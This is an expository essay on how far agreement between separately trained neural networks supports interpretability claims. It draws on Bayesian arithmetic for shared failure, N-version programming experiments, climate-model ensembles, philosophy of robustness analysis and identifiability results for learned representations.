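# Agreement between independently trained models as evidence for interpretability claims

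## What it means for two models to agree, and which claims agreement could support

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture, training data and training procedure, but they do not write the algorithm it learns, so researchers have to work that out by examining the trained network's internals. Their findings are hard to check because there is usually no known correct answer to compare them with. Researchers often support a finding by looking for the same thing in separately trained models and treating a match as evidence that the finding is sound.

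In a hypothetical but typical case, a text mentions "Ada Okafor" once, and "Ada" appears again some paragraphs later. A language model predicts "Okafor" as the next word. Researchers trace that prediction to two small components that together find the earlier "Ada" and copy the word that followed it. When they disable either component, the prediction fails. They then find a similar pair in four other language models and conclude that the mechanism is real.

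"Real" here could mean that the first model does work this way, that language models in general do, or that this way of completing names reflects something about text itself. The evidence from four more models supports these claims to very different degrees. How much it adds also depends on what the team counted as "a similar pair" and on what the five models already had in common.

### Inside a language model

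Most current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which does the same type of calculation with its own parameters. The numbers a layer produces for an input are its activations, and the activation vectors for a set of inputs make up that layer's representation.

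A transformer layer adds to the vectors it receives and does not replace them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token position separately. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, and each head computes, for every token, a set of weights over the tokens up to that point, then brings in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights.

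A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of neurons. Single neurons are poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. Analysts therefore often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope that each direction, called a latent, corresponds to one feature. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the analyst, carries out a given behaviour.

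Researchers test such an account by intervening on the model. In activation patching, they replace an internal activation with the one from another input. If they take a head's output from a text about "Ada Lindqvist" and insert it into the run on the Okafor text, and the prediction changes to "Lindqvist", then that head carries the surname. Ablation is a blunter method in which they remove the component and see what stops working.

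The pair of components in the example exists in real transformers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a head that copies into each token some information about the token before it. A second head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses this information to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to be predicted next. The researchers identify such heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where no memorised phrase could help. The study covers 34 transformers and more than 50,000 head ablations. In small attention-only models, the researchers had causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as the text gets longer. For large models, the evidence for this was correlational, and part of the argument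 was that many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones.

### From convergent learning to universality

The idea that separately trained networks might end up alike predates the transformer. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained one image classifier four times on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. They recorded each unit's responses to a set of test images, then paired the unit with the one in another network whose responses correlated with it most. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated almost perfectly and the worst at about 0.3, so some features had appeared in both networks and others in only one. Groups of units could also span a shared subspace without matching one by one. If one network uses six units for faces and the other uses five, one-to-one pairing leaves a unit unmatched even though neither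 network is missing any information about faces.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) generalized this into the universality hypothesis, which holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They showed units that detect curves, and units that detect a boundary between coarse and fine patterns, in four vision architectures, but called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that a high correlation between units in two networks does not establish that the units detect the same thing. For example, a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies respond to many of the same images. If universality holds in full, they wrote, researchers could draw up something like a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it for every new model. If it mostly fails, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and study each from scratch.

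*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) splits the universality hypothesis into a strong and a weak form. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, only general principles recur, and each model implements them in its own somewhat arbitrary way. The paper studied small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the shuffles of five objects. These networks shared a family of algorithms but differed in which members of it they used, which favours the weak form. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the literature, reaches the same conclusion.

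The terms have since changed meaning. Barez and colleagues use weak universality to mean that models converge on the same algorithms even where their representations differ, and strong universality to mean that the representations themselves approach a common form, which they discuss alongside the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under these definitions, a high similarity score between two models' activations counts towards strong universality. Under the older definitions of Chughtai and colleagues, the same score settles little, because different circuits could have produced those activations. The older definitions are therefore safer for claims about circuits.

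### Levels of agreement

Much of the confusion comes from the word "same". Two models can match at any of at least five levels.

| Level | Two models agree if | In the Okafor case |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | the same input gives the same output | both predict "Okafor" |
| Geometry of representations | inputs that lie close together in one model's activations also lie close together in the other's | both place texts that are about to repeat a name near one another |
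| Individual features | a direction or neuron in one model has a counterpart that responds to the same inputs | both have a direction for "the previous token was Ada" |
| Components of a circuit | corresponding heads or layers do the same job and connect in the same way | both have a previous-token head that feeds an induction head |
| Abstract algorithm | the models go through the same steps, whatever parts carry them out | both find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next |

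A match on one row does not bring the next row with it. The four classifiers of Li and colleagues had accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%, about as close as one could ask, and still contained units with no counterpart in the other networks. (Equal accuracy is itself a loose kind of agreement on outputs, because two networks can get different images wrong.)

Two models can also have representations with similar geometry at a given depth while the attention heads that wrote them differ. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style language models in 26 configurations, up to 50 times each, producing refits, which are copies with the same architecture and data but a different random seed. For every head, they searched the same layer of each refit for the head with the most similar attention pattern, then averaged these best similarities.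 In one eight-layer model, the average was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The residual stream was comparatively stable across refits.

Models with different architectures can also agree closely on one measure of attention and much less on another. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) summarises attention in two ways, token by token and head by head. A model's token profile agrees closely with the consensus of the other models on the same document (0.87) and hardly at all with their consensus on a different document (0.02). Head profiles, compared by relative depth, agree at only 0.37 across architectures, even though a single model's profile is almost identical from one half of the documents to the other (0.99). Strong agreement between token profiles is therefore very weak evidence that models divide the work among their heads in similar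 ways.

Whether two models agree on features depends on which transformations the analyst allows before comparing them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that networks trained from different seeds learn the same features up to a rotation, so their feature directions line up only after the analyst rotates one activation space onto the other. Agreement of this kind is enough to support the claim that both networks encode a property, but not the claim that a direction from one network can be used unchanged in the other.

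Researchers cannot match components across models by position alone. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but *LEMON* (2026) reports that an attention signal associated with hallucination is near its maximum at layer 30, head 13 of the Llama model and vanishes at the same position in the Mistral model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five ways in which components may correspond: in function, in when they develop during training, in position, in their relations to other components, or in the region of weight space they occupy. Trott considers only function strictly necessary. Trott tested timing and position for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds of each of four sizes of the Pythia language models. The heads appeared at about the same time in all the models,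 after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their position varied. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott identified these heads by their attention patterns alone, so the study does not establish that they have the same function in each model.

Two models may share only part of a mechanism. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe three stages by which Llama3-70B continues an abstract pattern: symbol abstraction heads turn tokens into variables, symbolic induction heads work out the next variable, and retrieval heads turn that variable back into a token. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) also reports symbol abstraction heads, in transformers trained from scratch on a similar task, but describes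 them as followed by a rotation mechanism that applies the rule to the query. The recurrence of symbol abstraction heads is good evidence about that type of head, but much weaker evidence that the whole three-stage circuit recurs.

### Three kinds of claim

The team with the Okafor circuit could be making any of three claims. A single-model claim is that these two heads in this network complete repeated names. A model-class claim is that networks of some kind generally do it this way. A task claim is that the algorithm reflects the task or the world rather than an accident of the data. Trott observes that interpretability researchers mostly aim for general statements but study whichever models are available, which nobody chose as a representative sample of possible models. Trott also defines a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, so a model-class claim should specify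 which of these may vary.

Whether a claim about a single model is true doesn't depend on any other network. The direct evidence for it comes from interventions on that model, and the main risk is that the method is biased. Suppose the team's procedure selects the head that scores highest on some test of name-copying from the 1,024 heads in a model like Llama-2-7B. That procedure will return a head from every model, including models that complete names by other means. Findings from five models would then all reflect the same error in the method.

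An artifact in the training data can make a claim about the task false even when claims about the models are true. For example, five networks might learn to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays, where the portable machine used for the sickest patients prints a small mark in the corner. If all five developed a feature for the mark, the single-model claim, that this network relies on the mark, would be true of each, and patching would confirm it. A model-class claim would also be true if the class were networks trained on that hospital's archive. But the task claim, that the feature captures something about pneumonia, would be false, because the mark is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

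Bali and colleagues touch on this when they warn against treating a circuit from a model trained on disease data as an account of the disease unless the circuit recurs across random initialisations. The warning is right, and recurrence does rule out accidents of the seed. But a circuit that relies on an accident of the data, such as the mark in the corner, would also pass their test, because every refit learns from the same X-rays.

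Disagreement between models also counts against some claims and not others. When two of the networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied solve the same group with different circuits, that is evidence against the strong form of universality, but not against the description of either circuit. The researchers checked their reading of the main network by ablation, and finding a different circuit in another network doesn't weaken that evidence. A failed replication weakens a claim about a single model only if the argument for that claim implied that other models would show the same thing, for instance because the researchers had reasoned that any network trained on this task must work this way.

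### What "independently trained" models still share

In most papers, "independently trained" means little more than that the models came from separate training runs. Models retrained with a different seed share everything except that seed. Models from different companies share less, but they usually still have something in common.

Training data is the most obvious common cause of agreement, since large language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. A shared tokenizer is easier to overlook. If two models receive "Okafor" split into the same tokens, they have to copy the same token sequence, and a match between their copying heads may partly reflect that split. Two models are not independent if one started from the other's weights or learned from its outputs.

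The effects of shared architecture and shared data are hard to separate once models have been trained. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) finds that models of one family, such as two sizes of Qwen3, have similar patterns of specialised attention heads. It attributes this to shared design and similar pretraining data, with no way to tell how much each contributes. Researchers can sometimes control for one of these causes. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scores how widely the dimensions of each model's representation recur among 162 models, then recomputes the scores using only models from other architecture families. The new scores correlate with the old at 0.83, so family resemblance explains rather little of the ranking. Any training images that the families share could still explain why dimensions recur.

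How far two networks agree can depend on the optimizer, the rule that updates the parameters during training, even though the optimizer has nothing to do with the task. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads matched much better across refits when they trained with AdamW, which shrinks the weights at every step in a way that plain Adam does not.

The last shared cause is the analyst, who usually uses the same prompts, thresholds and tools on every model. Tools can add disagreement as well as agreement. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) retrained SAEs with new random seeds and counted how many directions had a match in the retrained version. The share was 91.8% with 512 latents and 54.5% with 32,768. An analyst who trains one large SAE on each of two models and finds that about half the latents match cannot attribute the other half to differences between the models, because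 the SAEs alone could produce a gap that large.

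## How much agreement between models should raise confidence

Suppose the team with the Okafor circuit wants to make a model-class claim about it and runs the same yes-or-no test on several models. A string of yeses is strong evidence if the test's errors are independent across models, but surprisingly weak evidence if there is even a modest chance that the test goes wrong on all of them together.

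### The arithmetic of agreement

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the update. The odds on a claim after some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the Bayes factor. This factor is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Say the test gives a yes with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. One yes then has a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If an error on one model has no bearing on errors on the others, the probabilities multiply, and n yeses have a factor of

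B_n = (0.9/0.2)^n = 4.5^n.

Five yeses multiply the odds in favour of the claim by about 1,845, so a team that started at 100 to 1 against it would end at about 18 to 1 in favour.

Now add a 0.1 chance that the method is stuck, meaning that it gives a yes on every model whatever the truth. The procedure that reports the highest-scoring head in every model is stuck in this sense. There are now two ways to get n yeses. Either the method is stuck and the yeses are certain, or it works and the probabilities multiply as before. The factor becomes

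B_n = (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9^n) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2^n).

| Models tested, all yes | Factor if errors are independent | Factor with a 0.1 chance of a stuck method | Chance that the method is stuck, given the yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.25 | 17% |
| 3 | 91 | 7.1 | 23% |
| 5 | 1,845 | 6.3 | 27% |
| 10 | 3.4 million | 4.1 | 39% |
| 20 | 12 trillion | 2.1 | 65% |

(The last column assumes even odds on the claim beforehand.)

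The third column rises and then falls because a working test misses a real circuit one time in ten. Even if the claim is true, a working test gives twenty yeses in a row only about 12% of the time, while a stuck method gives them every time. A longer unbroken run is therefore stronger evidence of a stuck method, and results from a stuck method are not evidence about the claim.

Four yeses and a no would be stronger evidence for the team's claim than five yeses. A stuck method always returns yes, so a single no rules out that explanation. The result then multiplies the odds of the claim by 4.5^4 × (0.1/0.8), or about 51, compared with 6.3 for five yeses.

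The fall depends on the assumption that the test sometimes misses a real circuit. If the test never missed one, the factor would keep rising towards 10 as more models were tested. The factor cannot exceed 10 in either case, because its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least 0.1. To get a factor of 1,000, a team has to reduce the chance of a shared failure to below one in a thousand, which testing more models will not do.

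How much a second network should raise confidence depends on the kind of claim. If the claim is only about the first network, a positive result in the second is stronger evidence the more likely the two are to work alike. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the claim is either true of both or false of both. A positive result in the second network then has probability 0.76 if the claim is true of the first and 0.34 if it is false, so it multiplies the odds on the claim by 2.2, compared with 4.5 for a positive result from testing the first network directly. If the chance that they are alike is only 0.5, the factor is 1 and the second result is no evidence. For a claim about the task, models can agree wrongly because they share training data. If there is a 0.1 chance that an artifact of the training set would put the mechanism into every model trained on it, agreement between those models can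 multiply the odds by at most 10, however good the test is.

### Programs that fail together

The 0.1 in this example is an assumption. Shared failure is easiest to measure where the right answers are known, and software engineers measured it in the 1980s for N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The usual reliability calculations assumed that the versions would fail independently. Some engineers proposed treating any output on which two versions agreed as correct without checking it, which is very close to what the Okafor team is doing.

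In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at one university and eighteen at another each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, and each got a different set so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

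Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

Knight and Leveson traced about half of the faults to mistakes that two or more programmers had made. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles when the specification asked for a comparison of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but wrong at the limited precision the programs used. Others checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared faults, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Experience did not prevent them either, as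 the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

Critics blamed the joint failures on the students' working methods. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs that had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. They added that many joint failures occurred because the same inputs happened to expose different faults. These faults had no obvious connection and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

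Requiring a majority of three programs to agree still reduced failures, from 0.07% of inputs for the average single program to 0.004%. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have failed on about 0.0001% of inputs, roughly forty times less often. These numbers come from one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the results would carry over to other software.

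### The effective number of models

There is a simple way to express how much shared error costs. Suppose n models each estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The average of the n estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n−1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would be just as informative:

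n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)r).

Ten models with r = 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent models. A thousand would still count as fewer than two, because n_eff can never exceed 1/r.

This measure is about averages, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no findings. Unlike the Bayes factor in the example above, n_eff never falls when a model is added, because its formula takes the amount of shared error as known. In the example, the team did not know whether its method worked, and each further yes made it more likely that the method was stuck.

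Climate scientists have estimated the effective number of their own models. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) studied 24 models from the collection used for the fourth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For each of 35 quantities, such as precipitation and air temperature, they mapped each model's errors by comparing its simulated climate for 1979 to 1999 with observations. The maps were similar across models. For winter precipitation, the correlation between a model's errors and the average error pattern ranged from 0.52 for the least typical model to 0.81 for the most typical.

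Pennell and Reichler then removed the average error pattern from each map. Based on the remaining errors, the 24 models counted as 7.5 or 9 effective models, depending on the method. With the shared pattern left in, one of the two methods gave only three to four. Some research centres had contributed several versions of a model, and all nine pairs with significantly correlated errors came from the same centre or shared code. But dropping six of these models raised the effective number by less than 10%, so most of the dependence was shared across the field, not just among near-duplicates.

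Their lower estimate uses a different formula from the one above. If all pairs are equally correlated, it reduces to n/(1 + (n−1)r²), so ten models with r = 0.5 have an effective number of 3.1, compared with 1.8 under the formula above. Effective numbers from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

Climate researchers can identify the sources of the errors their models share more easily than they can correct for those errors. Kuma et al. (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, sorted models into 12 main families by shared code and found that models in the same family often have similar climate properties. Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla et al. (2025), in *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, name components that many centres use, such as the NEMO ocean model, which is part of both a British and a Norwegian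 climate model. They warn that researchers can mistake convergence from shared structure for strong agreement, and that the field still has no accepted definition of independence.

One reason for this is that models should agree where they are right. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that independence matters only for processes that observations do not constrain. If good data constrain a process, any decent model will represent it similarly, and that similarity should not count against the models. Dependence therefore varies with the question, so a single figure for a whole set of models can mislead. Likewise, the r in the formula has to be a correlation between errors, because a correlation between answers would penalise models for agreeing on the right answer.

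### Robustness analysis and its critics

Philosophers of science call this kind of inference robustness analysis, and have argued about it since the biologist Richard Levins proposed it in 1966 for models of populations. All such models contain false simplifications, so Levins suggested studying the same problem with several models that share a biological core but simplify in different ways. A result that holds in all of them probably comes from the core, or as Levins put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The standard example is the Volterra principle, that a poison that kills both predators and prey raises the proportion of prey. It holds in a simple model where prey cannot hide and also in models where they can.

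William Wimsatt argued that if n ways of detecting something fail independently, each with probability p, they all fail together with probability p^n, which shrinks quickly as n grows. The factor of 1,845 comes from the same reasoning and also assumes independence.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the idea in 1993. They pointed out that models with a common core are not independent, and Levins's method requires a common core. They also objected that comparing models adds no new observations of the world. Finding that a predator-prey result holds in five models does not make it fit the field data any better.

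Michael Weisberg replied that robustness analysis has a narrower purpose, which is to find conditional statements that, other things being equal, a result follows if the core is present. The analyst finds a result and a core that the models share, links the two, and then looks for conditions that break the link. Weisberg conceded that the procedure finds such statements but "does not confirm them". Their support has to come from whatever evidence originally justified that style of modelling.

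Other defenders tried to find a form of independence that models could satisfy. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that none of these attempts works for most sets of models. One proposal counted models as independent if deriving a result from the core plus one set of simplifications should not change anyone's expectation of deriving it from the core plus another set. But the first derivation should change that expectation, because both derivations use the same core.

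Harris also explains why the inference seems natural. Someone who reads 300 pounds on several scales from different manufacturers can safely conclude that this is their weight. It would be a strange coincidence if every scale were faulty in the same way, and the person's weight explains the readings because it causes them. No such process connects the real world to the conclusion of a mathematical model. If five models with different false assumptions agree, their agreement still needs explaining even if the conclusion is true, because its truth doesn't explain why these models got it right.

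Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, does not require independence at all. The main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of one plant jiggling in water and suspected that their unusual shape was responsible. Pollen from other plants moved too, which ruled that out. Powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, also moved, which ruled out a life force in the particles. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. Most of these experiments differed in only one respect, so they were far from independent. They were still good evidence for moving molecules in the liquid, because each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not ruled out.

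Schupbach considers a result that has already been detected by some means and that both the favoured hypothesis and a rival could explain. On his account, detecting the result again by a new means adds support for the favoured hypothesis if that hypothesis strongly leads one to expect the result and the rival strongly leads one to expect its absence.

An earlier paper, Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, takes the mathematics from the philosopher Paul Horwich. Suppose the hypotheses H1, H2 and so on cover all the possibilities, and the favoured one, H1, guarantees the evidence E. Then

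P(H1 | E) = P(H1) / [P(H1) + P(H2)P(E | H2) + P(H3)P(E | H3) + …].

Evidence can support H1 only if it would be unlikely under rival hypotheses, and it supports H1 most when it would be unlikely under the rivals that are still plausible.

Suppose the first finding in the Okafor case has three possible explanations. Networks with this architecture and training data may generally form the circuit (probability 0.4), the circuit may be an accident of one training run (0.3), or the method may find the circuit in anything (0.3). A refit is certain to show the circuit under the first and last explanations, and has a 0.2 probability of showing it if the original was an accident. Finding the circuit in one refit raises the probability of the general claim from 40% to 53%, and finding it in five raises it to 57%. More refits cannot raise it above about 57%, because a method that finds the circuit in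 anything would also find it in every refit. If the team instead finds the circuit in one refit but not in a network with random weights, the probability rises to 87%. The calculation requires a complete list of possible explanations, which Schupbach notes scientists seldom have.

Schupbach holds that his account works for theoretical models as well as for experiments, but Harris (2025) disputes this in *Robustness Reexamined*. Brown's particles moved in the real world, and moving molecules would explain why. But if several epidemic models predict that an intervention will wipe out a disease, its real-world success would not explain what happens inside the models. The hypothesis must also include the claim that the models are adequate, by more than luck, for predicting whether the intervention will work. Harris argues that Schupbach's conditions cannot be met if the models make incompatible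 assumptions about the system they describe, as models in epidemiology, economics and climate science often do.

In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen objects instead that Schupbach's mathematics assumes the favoured hypothesis makes the next detection almost certain. That is plausible only if everyone already expects the new model's differences from the old ones to be irrelevant, in which case there is little to learn from it. Lehtinen also argues that learning a model's results can reasonably change what modellers believe, because they do not know in advance everything that follows from their assumptions. This answers a 2025 objection by McLoone, Orzack and Sober that a model's results follow logically from its assumptions, so learning them is learning a tautology.

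The most straightforward defence of agreement among models is that of Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*. A model's output can be evidence, as when astronomers use a model of the solar system to date an ancient eclipse. Probability theory treats all evidence alike, wherever it comes from. So agreement among models should count for the same reasons, and to a degree that depends on the same factors, as agreement among experiments. For two pieces of evidence, the combined Bayes factor is

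B_12 = [S(H) / S(not H)] × B_1 × B_2,

where S is the probability of getting both results divided by the product of their separate probabilities, worked out once on the assumption that the claim is true and once on the assumption that it is false.

In the example with a possibly stuck method, a single yes has a factor of 3.25, so two yeses would have a combined factor of 10.6 if they were independent. Their actual combined factor is 6.1. S is almost exactly 1 if the claim is true but 1.73 if it is false, because two false yeses probably have the same cause. Agreement loses value when it would be a sign of common error, and this formula locates the loss better than a general demand for independence does. However, Dethier's argument doesn't establish the value of S in a real case, which is what most of the critics' worries are about.

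### What carries over to neural networks

Much of the philosophical criticism does not apply to interpretability, because a trained network is usually the thing under study, whereas a predator-prey model represents animals. If researchers claim that networks of some kind form induction heads, the networks in their sample are specimens of that kind, and examining another one is a new observation. Nobody could have deduced beforehand which circuit training would produce. Orzack and Sober's objection therefore has little force against claims about a class of models, and researchers can treat these claims much as biologists treat claims about a species, with the usual worries about small and unrepresentative samples. They can also use Weisberg's conditional form to state which shared ingredients, such as two layers of attention and training text that contains repetition, are enough to produce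 the circuit.

The criticism applies fully to task claims. If someone concludes from the five X-ray networks that their shared feature captures something about pneumonia, they are using the networks as evidence about the world, as climate scientists use climate models. The right hypothesis to test is then the longer one that Harris demands, which is that the feature reflects the disease and that these networks were in a position to learn it. The mark in the corner of the X-rays would make the second part false.

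In Harris's example, the reader steps on several scales to find one weight. An interpretability team that applies one method to five networks is instead weighing five people on one scale. Applying several methods to one network would be the equivalent of using several scales, and agreement among those methods supports a claim about that network far more directly than agreement from another network does.

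Networks that learn one task from the same data are rather like the programmers in the 27-program experiment, who worked from one specification, and language models do make many of the same mistakes. But Knight and Leveson could use a reference program to identify wrong outputs. Researchers rarely have anything like it for circuits, so they can count their method's positive results without knowing how many are false. Four programs that share the fault of comparing cosines are also four failures to an engineer, but four confirmed cases of a real mechanism to someone who studies how such programs work.

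The lack of a reference also makes it hard to estimate an effective number of networks. Pennell and Reichler could correlate model errors because they had observations to subtract. Without known answers, researchers can calculate only how similar the networks or the findings are, and that similarity reflects both shared errors and shared correct answers. Using a similarity score between two networks as r in the formula would therefore be a mistake.

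Interpretability has one large advantage over climate science, because anyone with moderate computing resources can train small networks to order. Researchers can change the seed, data, tokenizer or optimizer one at a time while holding the rest fixed, and choose the next network according to which rival explanations they haven't yet ruled out. Brown worked this way with his particles. Publicly released language models, by contrast, resemble what climate researchers call an ensemble of opportunity, a collection of whatever models the world's modelling centres chose to contribute.

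## What the training objective determines and what it leaves free

When two networks fit the same data equally well, some of their internal properties may have to match, while others can differ without affecting the output. Statisticians call a property identifiable if a perfect fit to the data leaves only one possible value for it. Often the data determine a property only up to some set of transformations, such as reordering or rotation. A comparison that ignores those transformations can miss real agreement.

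### The same function from different neurons

A network with two hidden neurons, whose activations are a and b, might output 3a + b. Swapping the neurons along with their output weights leaves the output unchanged, but neuron 1 of the old network becomes neuron 2 of the new one. Matching each neuron to its best-correlated partner in the other network corrects for the swap.

A third network has hidden activations a − b and a + b, and output weights 1 and 2. Its output is (a − b) + 2(a + b), which is also 3a + b. Its hidden activations are those of the first network rotated by 45 degrees and scaled up. If a and b are uncorrelated and vary equally, every neuron in the first network correlates with every neuron in the third at 0.71 or −0.71, so none has an exact match. With 512 neurons and a random rotation, a typical correlation would have a magnitude of about 0.04. An analyst who paired neurons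 one to one, as Li and colleagues did with image classifiers, would conclude that the networks had almost nothing in common, even though a single linear map turns one network's activations into the other's.

This rotation leaves the output unchanged only because the hidden neurons are linear. Many networks apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to each neuron separately. Swapping neurons still leaves the output unchanged, but rotating them can change it. If the networks use ReLU, then for a = 0 and b = 1 the first network outputs 1 and the third outputs 2.

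Transformers have both kinds of parts. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* lists the changes that leave a simple transformer's output untouched, provided that the surrounding weights change to match:

| Part | Free change | What an analyst cannot compare directly |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons (with ReLU) | reorder, or rescale by a positive factor | neuron numbers and sizes of activations |
| Attention heads within a layer | reorder | head numbers |
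| Vectors inside one head | rotate queries and keys together, or values and outputs together | single coordinates within a head |
| Residual stream | rotate, once the normalisation weights are folded into the neighbouring layers | single coordinates of the stream |

The same paper tests the last row on nine refits of Pythia-70m. From the third layer on, an SAE trained on one refit's residual stream reconstructed the others' activations less accurately than guessing their average would have. After one rotation, fitted on a single batch of text, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, as expected if training favoured no particular set of axes.

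This is decent evidence that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the refits have the same features. In the paper's smaller model, an SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance even in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so a high score does not require shared features. In the Pythia models, a latent's activity on two refits had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 after the rotation. The paper reports that at the middle layers, at least 99% of latents had a counterpart with a similar output direction before any rotation. A random rotation in 512 dimensions should have made such matches very rare, so at least one of these measurements is probably misleading.

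The training objective can leave much more than rotation free. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network. For a task that places items in a hierarchy, one perfect solution has hidden representations of the items that trace the outline of an elephant. Requiring the weights to be as small as possible fixes the hidden representations up to rotation and reflection, so the training data then determines all the similarities between items. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights also ties the representations to the task, but requiring robustness to noise in the inputs or good generalization does not. Two networks may therefore have similar geometry partly because engineers trained both with a penalty on large weights.

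### Identical predictions fix the last layer up to a linear map

For the final layer of a language model there is a much stronger result. Write f(x) for the last vector the model computes from a text x, and g(y) for the output vector belonging to token y. The model's probability for y as the next token is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Comparing each token with a fixed reference token y₀ removes the denominator:

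log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. The left-hand side is then the same for both models. If f has M dimensions, M suitable tokens give M linear equations, and solving them yields

f(x) = A f′(x),

with one invertible matrix A for all texts. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that a large family of models is identifiable in this sense, even though their parameters are not.

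The result holds only if the probabilities agree for every input and every token, and both models have the same set of tokens and the same M. The vectors f(x), and the differences between the vectors g(y), must also span all M dimensions. This diversity condition requires more tokens than dimensions, which language models easily have. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The two models can have different architectures and any number of layers, so the result doesn't show how either model computes f.

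It also relates the two models only to each other, not to the world, a distinction that *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) draws explicitly. A claim about the task needs a further result showing that the learned representation matches the variables that produced the data. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove such a result for classifiers, assuming that the true label probabilities depend on the underlying variables through a linear map followed by the same exponential formula. If the network has at least as many dimensions as the labels can distinguish, the part of its representation that affects the output is a linear function of the true variables. Any extra dimensions can contain anything. If the network has too few dimensions, the best representation is generally a nonlinear distortion of those variables.

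Matching individual neurons to individual variables also requires exactly as many neurons as variables, non-negative activations, a bias toward low activity, and sparse variables of a particular kind. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, with ten seeds per setting, all the networks recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear map, but individual neurons matched individual variables only when the variables were sparse and the activations were non-negative.

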